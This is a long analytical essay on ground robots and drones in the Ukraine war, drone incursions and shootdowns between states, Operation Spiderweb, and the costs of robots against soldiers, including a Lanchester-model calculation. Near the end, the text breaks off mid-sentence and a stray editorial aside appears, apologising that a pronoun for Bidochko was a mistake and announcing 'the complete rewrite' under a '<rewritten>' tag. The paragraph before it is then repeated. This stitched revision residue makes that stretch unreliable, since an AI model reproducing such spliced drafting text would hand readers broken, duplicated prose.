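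Robots have come closest to replacing soldiers in carrying supplies. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026. An infantryman can carry about 20 kilograms, so moving 300 tons on foot would take about 15,000 trips through the kill zone. Bidochko reports that the brigade also uses robots for all its evacuations of dead and wounded soldiers from the battlefield.

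In 2025, six robots were destroyed trying to reach a soldier who had been trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometer mission. A commander would have been very unlikely to send seven teams of soldiers to rescue one man.

Holding ground is harder to hand over to robots. Zinkevych told dev.ua that robots with machine guns had replaced infantry in defensive positions for six weeks. One robot usually lasts a much shorter time, so the unit must have serviced or rotated its machines. Guarding a position is also easier than clearing one and staying there under attack. Zinkevych thinks technology could take over as much as 80 percent of an infantryman's tasks, but that territory belongs to the side that has infantry on it. He also expects the enemy to concentrate its own machines on the soldiers who remain.

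The deputy commander of another brigade in the corps warned in LB.ua's *Якщо є нагода поповнити запас на позиціях це треба робити* (2026) that bad weather or jamming can stop both drones and ground robots. He wants every position to keep an emergency reserve of supplies so that its soldiers can hold out until deliveries resume.

Replacing soldiers at the front with robots creates work farther back. Zinkevych calculates that a robot with a heavy machine gun does the job of a crew of three or four, but it needs an operator, mechanics, a radio network and often a drone crew. The officer Koval interviewed said that nobody in Ukraine was systematically training engineers for the military. Operators can work in shifts from 50 kilometers away, where they are much safer than the soldiers they replace.

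Many of the new robots may only replace losses. TechRadar reports, without giving a period, that Ukraine loses 10 to 15 percent of the robots it deploys, though soldiers later repair many of those lost. If that figure applied to each mission, a robot would last seven to ten missions on average, and Ukraine would have lost roughly 3,100 to 4,700 robots in October. At that rate it would lose about 38,000 to 57,000 a year before repairs, so Zelensky's 50,000 would do little more than replace them.

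### Russia's robots and countermeasures

Russia used armed ground robots before the attack near Lyptsi. iDNES.cz's *Začíná nová éra válčení* describes two that Russia sent forward in 2024, one with a machine gun and one with a Soviet-era grenade launcher. A Ukrainian surveillance drone spotted them, and four attack drones destroyed them. Russia has also packed old tanks with explosives and driven them at Ukrainian positions by remote control.

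Ukrainian soldiers quoted in 24 Kanal's *Роботи проти (не)людей* (2026) believe their ground robots are well ahead of Russia's. They say their robots can work 10 to 15 kilometers away and return, while Russian ones usually manage about one kilometer. This is one side's assessment of its enemy. The soldiers also expect Russia to copy their designs.

Russia can stop Ukrainian ground robots without having good ones of its own. The FPV drones it already uses against trucks and soldiers work just as well against slow robots. Mines, gunfire and jamming also destroy or stop many robots, and nets like those at the school keep out drones that might support the robots. Most of these defenses were in place before Ukraine began attacking with ground robots, so Russia has had to change little.

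A more specialized answer is to attack the people who control the machines. Russia created a unit called Rubicon that hunts Ukrainian drone pilots. *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots* (Zoria, 2026) reports that during Vivaldi the Third Army Corps used drones without limit against every Rubicon position it found. Biletskyi says that Rubicon's morale fell sharply, and TechRadar reports that the unit withdrew from the area after losses. Both accounts come from the Ukrainian side, but they show how much effort the corps was willing to make to protect its operators.

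### Fighting on with fewer soldiers

The war in Ukraine is best suited to testing whether robots help an outnumbered army keep fighting. Axe reports that Ukraine is short of tens of thousands of trained infantry and struggles to fill its roughly 150 front-line brigades. Robots that carry supplies free its infantry for tasks that only people can do. Evidence from several brigades and the ministry's mission records supports this, and that evidence does not depend on counts of Russian deaths.

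Robots may also help the army keep people who would not serve as assault infantry. Zinkevych told dev.ua that half of his company's soldiers had gone absent without leave from other units. Some joined the company by choice, because it would train them and not send them straight into an assault. The police had caught others, most of whom he described as unmotivated. This is only one company, but it suggests that an army can gain soldiers by offering them work at a distance from the enemy.

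The evidence on robots' fighting power is weaker. Robots without infantry have captured a trench and destroyed a school. Russia has described the outcome of only one attempt with dozens of attack robots, and that attempt failed. In Vivaldi, a successful offensive used robots, but it also used jamming, aerial drones, armored trucks and a reorganized command. To separate the robots' contribution, researchers would need records of similar assaults with and without robots, including assaults that failed.

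Robots could plausibly prolong the war in Ukraine by allowing Ukraine to keep fighting when it might otherwise run out of infantry. Gartzke expected robotic wars to drag on for a different reason, that neither side would suffer enough to give in, but people in Ukraine are still dying in enormous numbers. Zelensky claimed that 54,400 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in October 2026, a month with a record number of robot missions, though this figure comes from only one side. Robots could also shorten the war if they persuaded Russia's leaders that further attacks would fail. We can't tell from a single war which effect is larger.

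The war also cannot show whether robots make leaders more willing to start one. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, no Ukrainian company made ground robots, according to Kabachynskyi. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told TechRadar that remotely operated weapons risk lowering the threshold for using force, but she considers Ukraine's use of them necessary.

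Decisions inside the war give a small hint about whether robots make leaders more willing to start one. Ukrainian commanders kept losing soldiers at the trench in the Kharkiv region until they sent robots, and at Kupiansk they chose robots because driving the Russians out with drones and artillery would have cost too much. In both cases robots made a local attack more attractive to officers already at war, but a president deciding whether to break a peace has much more to lose than a trench or a few robots.

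## Crises between states after drone incursions and shootdowns

Governments have had to decide how to respond to lost and intruding drones in real crises as well as in wargames. The table compares five drone incidents since 2015 with the loss of one crewed jet. It excludes attacks during open fighting between two states.

| Incident | What was lost or hit | Deaths | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
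| Turkey shoots down a Russian drone, October 2015 | A drone | None | No visible Russian response |
| Turkey shoots down a Russian jet, November 2015 | A crewed aircraft | One airman and one rescuer | Russian airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels in Syria |
| Iran shoots down an American drone, June 2019 | A $130 million drone | None | The United States prepares airstrikes, then cancels them |
| A drone hits an American base in Jordan, January 2024 | Soldiers' quarters | Three soldiers | American airstrikes in Iraq and Syria |
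| About 20 Russian drones enter Poland, September 2025 | Several houses and at least four of the drones | None | NATO consultations and more air patrols |
| A Russian drone hits an apartment block in Romania, May 2026 | A top-floor apartment | None, but two people injured | Romania closes a Russian consulate and later starts shooting drones down |

### Turkey, Iran and Jordan

The two Turkish shootdowns are the closest real crises have come to an experiment, and The World, an American radio program, calls them "a grim A-B test". Russia publicly ignored the loss of its drone, which had strayed into Turkish airspace. After losing the jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

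The two incidents differed in more than the presence of a crew. The jet was worth far more than the drone, and it was the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down in six weeks, so Russia's leaders may have run out of patience. Lin-Greenberg thinks governments can often keep the loss of a drone quiet, but Russia's leaders could not have done that with the jet. Even after an airman died, Russia attacked rebels whom Turkey supported rather than Turkey itself, a NATO member.

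On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump said afterward, "We had nobody in the drone," and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". He also said he had called off strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due, because a general had told him they might kill 150 people. He considered that out of proportion to the loss of a drone.

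This is good evidence for remote-controlled restraint because the leader who made the decision gave the reason himself. But Trump may have had other motives for avoiding a war and cited the lack of a crew because it was a convenient explanation. If his account is accurate, the loss of a drone also brought the two countries within minutes of an attack that could have killed many people.

The United States showed less restraint after a drone killed its soldiers in Jordan. It was the first deadly air attack on American soldiers since the Korean War, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* The United States hit more than 85 targets in response, a much larger reaction than most earlier drone attacks on its troops in the region had provoked. Lin-Greenberg's teams reacted similarly when they lost a crew.

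### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked each other with large numbers of drones in May 2025. The crisis began on April 22, when attackers massacred 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of organizing the attack, and Pakistan denied it (BASIC, *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis*, 2026).

Just after midnight on May 7, India struck nine places that it called terrorist camps. Layton, in *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War*, writes that it attacked seven of them, near the border, with guided artillery and drones, and used cruise missiles for the deeper strikes. NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* reports that Pakistan then shot down four Indian jets and that night sent drones against military bases in 15 places. On May 8, Indian drones struck Pakistani radar sites, and Pakistan launched missiles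 and drones at 36 places. The exchanges grew for two more days.

The 2025 war between India and Pakistan lasted 88 hours, according to *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026). The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) finds that the war went beyond earlier limits in its geographic reach, the weapons used and their effects, and credits mainly American diplomacy with ending it. BASIC also cites confidence-building measures and face-saving accounts of the war as factors in its ending.

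Drones did not start this conflict, and it is hard to say whether they made it worse. They may have let each government retaliate without sending more pilots over the border and risking heavier losses and more anger, but they may also have let both governments attack dozens of places that they would not have risked pilots to reach. The case shows that using drones does not keep a crisis small once people have died.

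Drones continued to cross the border after the ceasefire, but these incidents did not lead to another war. NDTV's *Multiple Drone Intrusion Attempts Reported Near Line Of Control In J&K* reported at least five incursions on one day in January 2026, when Indian troops fired machine guns at the drones and then searched the area for smuggled weapons and drugs. Kashmir Life's *9 Drone Intrusions Reported Along Jammu Kashmir International Border in 2025-26* cites an Indian defense ministry count of 863 intrusions in a year. Kandhari's *Drone shot down over Akhnoor, along LoC* (2026) reports that at the end of July, Indian soldiers shot down a suspected Pakistani drone hovering over a security installation.

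### Russian drones over NATO territory

When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of September 9, 2025, allied jets shot down four of them. They had never done so over Poland before, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* (2026). Poland then asked for consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty. A member can request these when it believes its security is under threat, and they do not commit anyone to military action, according to Straight Arrow News' *Russian drone hits Romania, raising new NATO alarm*. NATO also began Eastern Sentry, a mission to strengthen its defenses near Russia and Ukraine.

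Later that month three crewed Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace. According to MIT News, NATO jets intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down. This matches the preference the CNAS survey found for shooting at machines rather than pilots.

On May 29, 2026, a drone exploded on the roof of a ten-story apartment block in Galati, Romania, and a woman and a 14-year-old boy suffered burns. These were the first injuries from a drone incursion in a densely populated part of a NATO country. Defense News' *Romania says Russian drone hit apartment block* (2026) reports that the drone spent only four minutes in Romanian airspace. Romania had sent up two F-16s, but officials decided that shooting the drone down would put residents in too much danger.

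Romania expelled the Russian consul in Constanta and closed the consulate. It considered invoking NATO's Article 4 but decided against it, partly for fear of causing panic at home, according to BBC sources cited in Kommersant's *Редкий дрон долетел до Румынии*. The Russian newspaper also reports that President Nicusor Dan said Ukrainian air defenses had hit the drone and knocked it off course. President Putin questioned whether the drone was Russian and offered to examine the wreckage. Doubts about the intent and even the ownership gave Romania an easy way to avoid treating the explosion as an attack.

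Governments nevertheless became readier to fire. A NATO jet shot down a drone over Estonia for the first time on May 19, and others did so over Latvia in June and August. Many drones in the Baltic region are Ukrainian ones diverted by Russian jamming. Romania shot down its first drone on July 24. According to NATO's statement, as reproduced in Digi24's *Mesajul NATO despre drona doborâtă în România* (2026), two Romanian and two Italian jets took off to identify the drone and received permission to fire only after it had crossed the border. Romanian forces destroyed three more drones in the following weeks and two jet-powered ones in October (Zoria, *Romania downs two Russian jet drones near Sulina*, 2026). NATO shot down a drone over Lithuania in September (Euronews, *NATO 'committed and ready' after shooting down drone over Lithuania*, 2026). In November, NATO jets tried twice to shoot down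 another there and failed (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026).

On November 20, three Russian weapons fell in southeastern Poland without hurting anyone. Early reports described two missiles and a suspected drone (e.g., PBS News, *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace*, 2026). Prosecutors later identified all three as Kh-101 cruise missiles (Ion, *Polonia a autorizat doborârea unei drone*, 2026). One landed about 22 miles (35 kilometers) from an exercise by European armies preparing for a possible mission in Ukraine. A Swedish pilot had permission to shoot at one missile but could not see it in bad weather (The Vanguard USA, *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland*, 2026).

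Prime Minister Donald Tusk called the incident a provocation. A few hours earlier, Trump had said that Putin had previously sent drones and missiles into Poland "by mistake", a view Tusk rejected, according to Antena 3's *Donald Tusk spune că intrarea rachetei rusești pe teritoriul Poloniei*. Poland did not invoke Article 4 this time and instead asked for radar aircraft and F-35 fighters. UNIAN's *Poland Urges NATO to Step Up Defense* quotes an analyst who thinks Article 4 loses its value if members use it constantly. Four days later, a Russian reconnaissance drone crossed the border for a few minutes. The Polish army had permission to destroy it but let it turn back because of the risk to civilians.

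In all these cases NATO used force only over its own territory or waters, and never against the Russian units that launched the drones. The absence of a crew cannot fully explain this restraint, since the allies were the ones under attack and had lost no machine or crew of their own, and they reacted to cruise missiles much as they had to drones. The Romanian analyst Iulian Chifu told the Kyiv Independent that many governments fear Russia would treat them as parties to the war if they opened fire. The lack of deaths also made restraint easier. A missile killed two people in Poland in November 2022, but investigators concluded that Ukrainian air defenses had fired it while repelling a Russian attack, as UA.News' *An “Air Shield” for Warsaw* (2026) recounts. NATO has not yet had to respond to a drone that Russia had clearly aimed at its territory and that killed several people.

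### Operation Spiderweb

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used small FPV drones to attack long-range bombers at air bases across Russia. Russia uses the bombers to launch missiles at Ukrainian cities, and many can also carry nuclear weapons.

CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes how Ukraine's agents, after more than 18 months of planning, smuggled about 150 drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers who did not know what they were carrying parked near the bases at set times. The cabin roofs opened by remote control, and 117 drones took off too close for air defenses to react in time. The trucks then self-destructed. Ukraine had already moved its agents out of Russia. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine.

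Estimates of the damage vary widely. The table combines figures from the first CSIS article, from The Insider and from Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*

| Who made the estimate | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian officials | 41 hit, at least 13 of them destroyed |
| DeepState, a Ukrainian open-source project | 25 under attack in the SBU's video |
| CyberBoroshno, another such project | 22 or 23 hit, including 19 bombers |
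| Jane's, a defense intelligence company | At least 22 destroyed or heavily damaged |
| Black Bird Group, a Finnish team of analysts | 11 bombers destroyed, up to 8 more damaged |

The independent counts are minimums, because video and satellite images do not show everything. Ukraine's total also covers damaged aircraft and types other than bombers, such as the A-50 radar plane. Some of the bombers may have been unable to fly before the attack. Others had fuel in their tanks, which suggests Russia was about to use them.

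The two CSIS articles give conflicting accounts of how autonomous the drones were. One says the drones found and struck their targets independently, using software trained to recognize Russian aircraft. The other says operators outside Russia controlled them through Russian mobile phone networks, with an autopilot to keep them stable when the signal lagged. It says image recognition probably helped the operators aim at weak points such as fuel tanks, but that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike. The second account is more detailed and explains how the control link worked, so Spiderweb is best classed as a remotely operated attack with some automated help.

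Russia's public reaction was muted at first. Its nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on critical military sites if the attacks would disrupt retaliation by its nuclear forces, and CSIS judges that Spiderweb met this condition. Yet Russia showed no public sign of changing its nuclear posture. Putin promised Trump that he would respond, and Russia bombarded Ukrainian cities heavily over the next week. But Russia had launched a record 472 drones the night before Spiderweb, so it is hard to tell how much of the later bombing was retaliation.

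CSIS finds that Russia reacted mildly in 2023 when Ukraine destroyed bombers with its own drones, but more strongly to attacks that it linked to Western support. In November 2024, for example, Russia fired a nuclear-capable missile after Ukraine had used Western missiles against targets in Russia. Western support for an attack may therefore have mattered more to Russia than whether the weapon had a crew.

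Analysts also disagree about what the attack means for nuclear stability. Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* links the attack to a coming crisis in strategic stability. Starchak (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, worries about how Russia will develop its nuclear forces now that arms control is not functioning. Missile Matters gives reasons for less concern. Bombers make up only about 10 percent of Russia's deployed strategic launchers, and Russia does not expect them to survive a nuclear war, so it relies on submarines and mobile missiles to strike back.

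The calmer view fits the numbers better. CSIS estimates that about 65 Russian bombers have a strategic nuclear role and that weapons launched from aircraft account for 586 of Russia's 2,832 strategic warheads. Black Bird Group's 11 destroyed aircraft include seven bombers of a type with that role. If every bomber carries an equal share of the warheads, the attack removed the means to deliver

7/65 × 586/2,832 ≈ 2 percent

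of the total. Ukraine's claim to have hit 34 percent of Russia's missile-carrying bombers would raise this only to about 7 percent.

The method used in Spiderweb is more worrying than the raid itself. Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025) raises the question of what would stop Ukraine from attacking missile silos or nuclear submarines in the same way. A small drone cannot break open a hardened silo, but it might damage a submarine in port or a missile truck in the open. According to Missile Matters, Russia would probably see the destruction of a docked missile submarine as far more serious than the loss of bombers. A state that keeps most of its nuclear weapons at a few bases has more to fear from such an attack than Russia does.

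### Lyall's case that drones destabilize

In December 2020 the political scientist Jason Lyall argued in Foreign Affairs that drones were making wars between states more likely. Majalla reprinted the essay as *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics*. Lyall drew his evidence from the wars in Libya, Syria, Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan defeated Armenia that year. Azerbaijan sent old biplanes, converted to fly without pilots, over Armenian positions and lost 11 of them. When the Armenians switched on their radars to track the biplanes, they revealed the location of their air defenses, which Azerbaijan then destroyed with drones.

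Lyall argues that drones let a state seize territory quickly because they are cheap enough to lose in large numbers, and defenses against them cost more than the drones do. Leaders who think this advantage is temporary have a reason to reopen a frozen conflict before the advantage disappears. He adds that drones need artillery and ground troops to be effective, and that they "do not cause conflict so much as they enable it".

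The incidents over Turkey, Iran and NATO territory support Lin-Greenberg's view that drone incidents tend to stay small. They do little to refute Lyall, because his claim is about a government's decision to start a war for territory. Testing it would require comparing how often similar frozen conflicts restarted with and without drones. Lyall adds that of the next ten countries likely to get armed drones, nine were in territorial disputes or internal wars. He offers this as a warning, but it is also the selection problem that affects the statistical studies.

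One of his cases supports both sides of the argument. In February 2020 a Syrian airstrike killed 36 Turkish soldiers, and Turkey retaliated with drones, destroying dozens of armored vehicles and killing at least hundreds of Syrian troops. The Turkish deaths provoked the retaliation, and drones made it easier for Turkey to carry out. The fighting ended within days, after Russia asked for a ceasefire on Syria's behalf.

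### Why quiet incidents can mislead

If governments send drones mostly where they expect little retaliation, few recorded incursions will lead to retaliation, even if sending drones elsewhere would be dangerous. Governments usually escort crewed intruders out of their airspace, so the few crewed aircraft they do shoot down tend to come from disputes that are already bitter. A harsh reaction in those cases may owe as much to the dispute as to the pilot's death. Some drone losses never become public, so the number of incidents that ended quietly is unknown.

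Public counts of drone incursions are unreliable. Defense News reported in late May 2026 that Russian drones had breached Romanian airspace 28 times since Russia began attacking Ukraine's Danube ports. The Kyiv Independent reports more than 40 incursions in the first half of 2026 alone. The two figures are probably based on different definitions.

A small risk per incident can become a large one when incidents are frequent. If each incident has a probability *p* of leading to serious fighting and they are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* incidents does so is

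1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each incident had a one-in-a-thousand risk of leading to serious fighting, 40 incidents a year would mean a 4 percent chance of serious fighting that year, and 863 would mean a 58 percent chance. Even if all 40 incidents ended peacefully, the risk could still be as high as 7 percent per incident, so a quiet record does not prove that it is as low as one in a thousand.

Real incidents influence one another. Two governments may learn what each will tolerate, which would make later incidents safer, but they may also lose patience or test how far they can go. On August 12, 2026, NATO's governing council discussed the violations in Poland and Romania (NATO (2026)). In a statement quoted by Tastan Sevinc (2026) in *NATO condemns Russian airspace violations in Poland, Romania*, it accused Russia of an "increasing tolerance for risk". In September Tusk told the Polish parliament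 that, according to intelligence assessments, Russia was planning drone and missile strikes on countries that support Ukraine. Judging by the headline of Meduza's *Poland’s prime minister says Russia is preparing ‘accidental’ drone and missile strikes* (2026), he said Russia would pass them off as accidents.

By early December, Poland's chief of staff, Wiesław Kukuła, had warned his NATO counterparts that the alliance did not have enough air defenses. In a letter described by the Greek news site Dnews, he interpreted the November missiles as an attempt to divide Europe from the United States. If he is right, Russia has a reason to continue the incidents while keeping each one too small to justify a military response.

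## Cost and production figures, and who gains from them

Robotic forces shift the balance of power if a state can buy machines more easily than it can recruit soldiers. That would help countries with money and factories more than countries with large populations. It would also help Ukraine, which has roughly a quarter of Russia's population, unless Russia bought more machines than Ukraine did.

### What robots and soldiers cost

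TechRadar reports that Ukraine pays about $30,000 for an average ground robot and about $50,000 for one with a machine gun. If Ukraine loses 10 to 15 percent of its robots per mission, each mission with an armed robot costs about $5,000 to $7,500 in lost machines, not counting repairs.

The table shows what the Russian and Ukrainian governments pay for soldiers, converted at about 84 rubles or 42 hryvnias to the dollar. The Russian federal bonus comes from Meduza's *Russia’s Defense Ministry proposed bigger bonuses for new soldiers* (2026) and the typical regional bonus from UNN's *Russia increased payments to millions, but the number of contract soldiers declined* (2026). The other Russian figures come from Kluge's *Russian recruitment roundup, September 2026* (2026), which tracks recruitment through budget data. The Ukrainian bonus is for a one-year contract that the government introduced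 in 2025.

| Payment | Amount | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Russian federal bonus for signing a contract | 400,000 rubles | $4,700 |
| Typical Russian regional bonus | 1.8 million rubles | $21,000 |
| Regional bonus in Volgograd | 3.4 million rubles | $40,000 |
| Russian federal payment to a dead soldier's family | Over 10 million rubles | Over $118,000 |
| Ukrainian bonus for volunteers aged 18 to 24 | 1 million hryvnias | $24,000 |
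| Ukrainian payment to a dead soldier's family | 15 million hryvnias | $360,000 |

A Russian recruit who signs for the typical bonus and is later killed costs the state at least $145,000 in these payments, not counting pay, training and equipment. That sum would buy almost five average ground robots or nearly three armed ones. Mobilized Russian soldiers receive a monthly supplement of 158,000 rubles (about $22,500 a year), according to Kluge's *The composition of Russian forces in Ukraine* (2026). Recruiters also charge fees. The Insider's *Russian regions are cutting back on bonus payments for contract soldiers* (2026) reports that the Irkutsk region pays a middleman 1.5 million rubles ($18,000) for each foreigner who signs up.

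Ukraine drafts most of its soldiers, so its bonus is a poor measure of what an ordinary soldier costs. The payment to families is a better measure of what the government spends when a soldier dies. Ukraine lost six ground robots trying to rescue one trapped soldier. At the average price, the robots were worth about $180,000, half of what his family would have received if he had died.

Russia is also getting fewer soldiers for its money. Kluge counts 234,000 new contracts from January to August 2026, down from 260,000 in the same months of 2025, despite much higher payouts and more coercion. At typical bonuses, those contracts cost about $6.1 billion, enough to buy 200,000 ground robots. On December 4 the defense ministry proposed raising the federal bonus to 600,000 rubles, then withdrew the plan within hours. Mordovia set its bonus at 3 million rubles in August and within a month cut it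 to 800,000 because it had trouble financing the payments, according to The Insider.

Money can also make deaths less politically damaging. Kluge thinks the large federal payments pacify families and make their neighbors envious, which makes protest less likely. If so, a government that can afford such payments has less need for robots to avoid public anger over casualties.

### How many robots it takes to beat soldiers

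Prices do not show how many robots an army would need. In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a model of a battle in which everyone can aim at any enemy, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting. Let *S* be the number of soldiers and *R* the number of robots. If each soldier destroys *a* robots an hour and each robot disables *b* soldiers an hour, then

d*R*/d*t* = −*aS*

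d*S*/d*t* = −*bR*

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives *bR* d*R* = *aS* d*S*. Integrating both sides shows that one quantity stays the same throughout the battle:

*bR*² − *aS*² = constant

If the constant is positive, the robots win. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers.

Suppose 100 soldiers each destroy 0.05 robots an hour, and 150 robots each disable 0.025 soldiers an hour. The soldiers' strength is 0.05 × 100² = 500, and the robots' strength is 0.025 × 150² = 562.5. The robots win, and their remaining strength is the difference, 62.5. Since 0.025 × 50² = 62.5, 50 robots survive. The 100 lost robots cost $5 million at $50,000 each. If the soldiers were Russian and all of them died, Russia's bonuses and death payments would come to about $14.5 million.

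The two sides are equal when *bR*² = *aS*², so parity requires

*R*/*S* = √(*a*/*b*) = √2 ≈ 1.41

Robots half as effective as soldiers therefore need to outnumber them by only 1.41 to 1 for parity. Larger robot forces also lose fewer machines, because they disable the soldiers sooner.

| Robots sent | Robots lost | Cost of lost robots | Soldiers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 130 | $6.5 million | 39 |
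| 150 | 100 | $5.0 million | 0 |
| 200 | 59 | $2.9 million | 0 |
| 300 | 35 | $1.8 million | 0 |

Sending 300 armed robots instead of 150 reduces losses by over $3 million, but the army must first spend $15 million instead of $7.5 million. This favors a state that can pay for a large force in advance.

### Where the model fails

The square law assumes that every robot can see and shoot at the soldiers. But soldiers hide in trenches and basements, and mines or narrow roads may force robots to arrive one at a time. The battle is then closer to a series of duels. If soldiers win two duels for every one they lose, 150 robots disable only 75 soldiers before they are all lost. Parity then takes two robots per soldier, instead of 1.41 under the square law.

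Jamming could also reverse the result. In the example, the robots lose if jamming cuts their effectiveness by more than about 11 percent, because a jammed robot is still a target. If it cuts their effectiveness by 20 percent, the army loses all 150 robots, worth $7.5 million, and 32 opposing soldiers are still fighting.

The model also leaves out supply, operators and support crews. The battle in the example would take about 50 hours, but most ground robots last about a day, so the army would have to bring up fresh batteries and ammunition under fire. If each operator controls one robot, 150 robots need 150 operators per shift, plus support crews. One strike on the operators' shelter could disable many robots at once.

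Ground robots are cheap compared with soldiers, but the defenders usually have drones as well, and these cost far less than the robots. A basic FPV drone costs roughly $500. Even if it takes ten of them to stop one ground robot, the defender spends $5,000 to stop a machine worth $30,000 to $50,000.

These numbers are part of the reason Ukraine buys ground robots mainly for transport. Censor.NET's *Since beginning of year, more than 22,000 ground-based robotic systems* (2026) reports that supply vehicles make up the vast majority of this year's orders. A supply robot carries 200 to 600 kilograms, which would take a soldier 10 to 30 trips. Bidochko writes that the robots mainly take over labor and add little firepower. He 

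I don't know Bidochko's gender, so "He" was a mistake. This is the complete rewrite:

<rewritten>
These numbers are part of the reason Ukraine buys ground robots mainly for transport. Censor.NET's *Since beginning of year, more than 22,000 ground-based robotic systems* (2026) reports that supply vehicles make up the vast majority of this year's orders. A supply robot carries 200 to 600 kilograms, which would take a soldier 10 to 30 trips. Bidochko writes that the robots mainly take over labor and add little firepower, and that one Ukrainian regiment uses them for up to 90 percent of its deliveries.

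### Population against industry

*Russia's overwhelming manpower advantage against Ukraine is starting to wane* (Kent, 2026) quotes Nigel Gould-Davies of the International Institute for Strategic Studies on why people are now scarcer than money in Russia. A state can build a factory or raise funds, he says, but it "cannot dictate the birth rate". If machines can replace soldiers, industrial output should therefore matter more in war and population less.

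Production figures are hard to compare because some describe output and others describe plans or capacity. The estimates for Ukraine and China below come from TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* (2026), and the figure for Ukraine's capacity comes from *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026) gives Ukraine's estimate of Russian production. Denis Manturov, a Russian deputy prime minister, described Russia's capacity to Kommersant. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll gave the American figure in November 2025.

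| Country | Drones per year | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 4 million in 2025, 5 to 6 million in 2026 | Analysts' estimates of output |
| Ukraine | Over 8 million | Capacity for FPV drones, according to its security council |
| Russia | About 4 million in 2025, over 7 million in 2026 | FPV output and plans, according to Ukraine |
| Russia | About 5.5 million | Capacity for FPV drones, at 15,000 a day |
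| China | About 2 million | Output, mostly simple civilian drones |
| United States | About 50,000 | The US Army's purchases in 2025 |

Ukraine makes about as many drones as Russia, which supports the idea that population matters less, but it relies heavily on allies' money to do so. A Ukrainian deputy defense minister told NATO lawmakers that the country could make 20 million military drones a year if allies paid for them. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that 15.4 billion euros of EU defense support for 2026 was still unused in October. Allies that will not send soldiers to fight for Ukraine will pay for its drones, so a small country can get outside help with arms production more easily than it can get troops.

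The headline of that article overstates the growth. The ministry said deliveries were almost 3.7 times those of a year earlier, an increase of about 270 percent. Analysts expect total output to grow by only about 50 percent. The difference may arise because the ministry now buys drones that volunteers or individual units used to buy.

Drone warfare still requires many people. According to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Russia plans to expand its drone forces from 101,000 to 165,500 troops by the end of 2026. Kent reports that Russian arms factories already work around the clock and that the country has a severe labor shortage. Replacing infantry with machines moves part of that shortage to factories and operator schools.

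China's and America's low production figures reflect peacetime demand and are a poor guide to what either could build in a war. China in particular could turn its huge civilian electronics industry to weapons production.

### Parts and purchasing programs

Chinese companies supply many of the motors, batteries and cameras in both armies' small drones. China also makes around 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets, which the motors need. Ukraine's security council says the country now makes components domestically, but a factory that winds its own motors may still import the magnets. China tightened its export controls on drone parts in September 2024. A country that supplies both sides can influence a war by deciding whose orders to delay, so the shift from population to industry as the basis of military strength may benefit China more than either army.

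Russia has a similar problem with materials for its long-range drones. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked documents about a carbon fiber plant in Tatarstan that could yield 28,000 more drone bodies a year. That would raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78 percent by 2029, which implies current production of about 36,000 a year. The estimate covers only the bodies, and each drone also needs an engine and electronics.

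Ukraine is trying to make its ground robots more uniform. By April 2026 it had more than 280 companies working on them and more than 550 designs, according to Delo.ua's *Минобороны заключило 19 контрактов на 11 млрд грн на наземные роботизированные комплексы* (2026). So many types make it hard to train mechanics and stock spare parts. Mukhina (2026) reports in *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications* that in August the government held its first tender for ground robots built to the defense ministry's specifications, and that no maker could win more than half of any class. That limit makes it harder for Russia to halt supply by bombing one factory.

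The United States is spending much less on ground robots. It committed more than $115 million to them in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* (2026). At Ukrainian prices, that sum would buy fewer than 4,000 robots, but the Pentagon is pursuing more complex autonomous systems.

America has a larger program for small attack drones, called Drone Dominance. When the Pentagon launched it in late 2025, it planned to spend about $1 billion and buy hundreds of thousands of drones by the end of 2027. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has ordered 1,320 drones from a Ukrainian company under the program. In July 2026 Ukraine issued its first license to export finished combat drones to the US Army. These sales by a much poorer country to the world's richest military suggest that wartime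 experience can matter as much as wealth.

China showed its own ground robots, including four-legged "robot wolves", at a military parade in September 2025, but the parade is not evidence of how many it has or how well they work.

### Nagorno-Karabakh and the advantage of attacking

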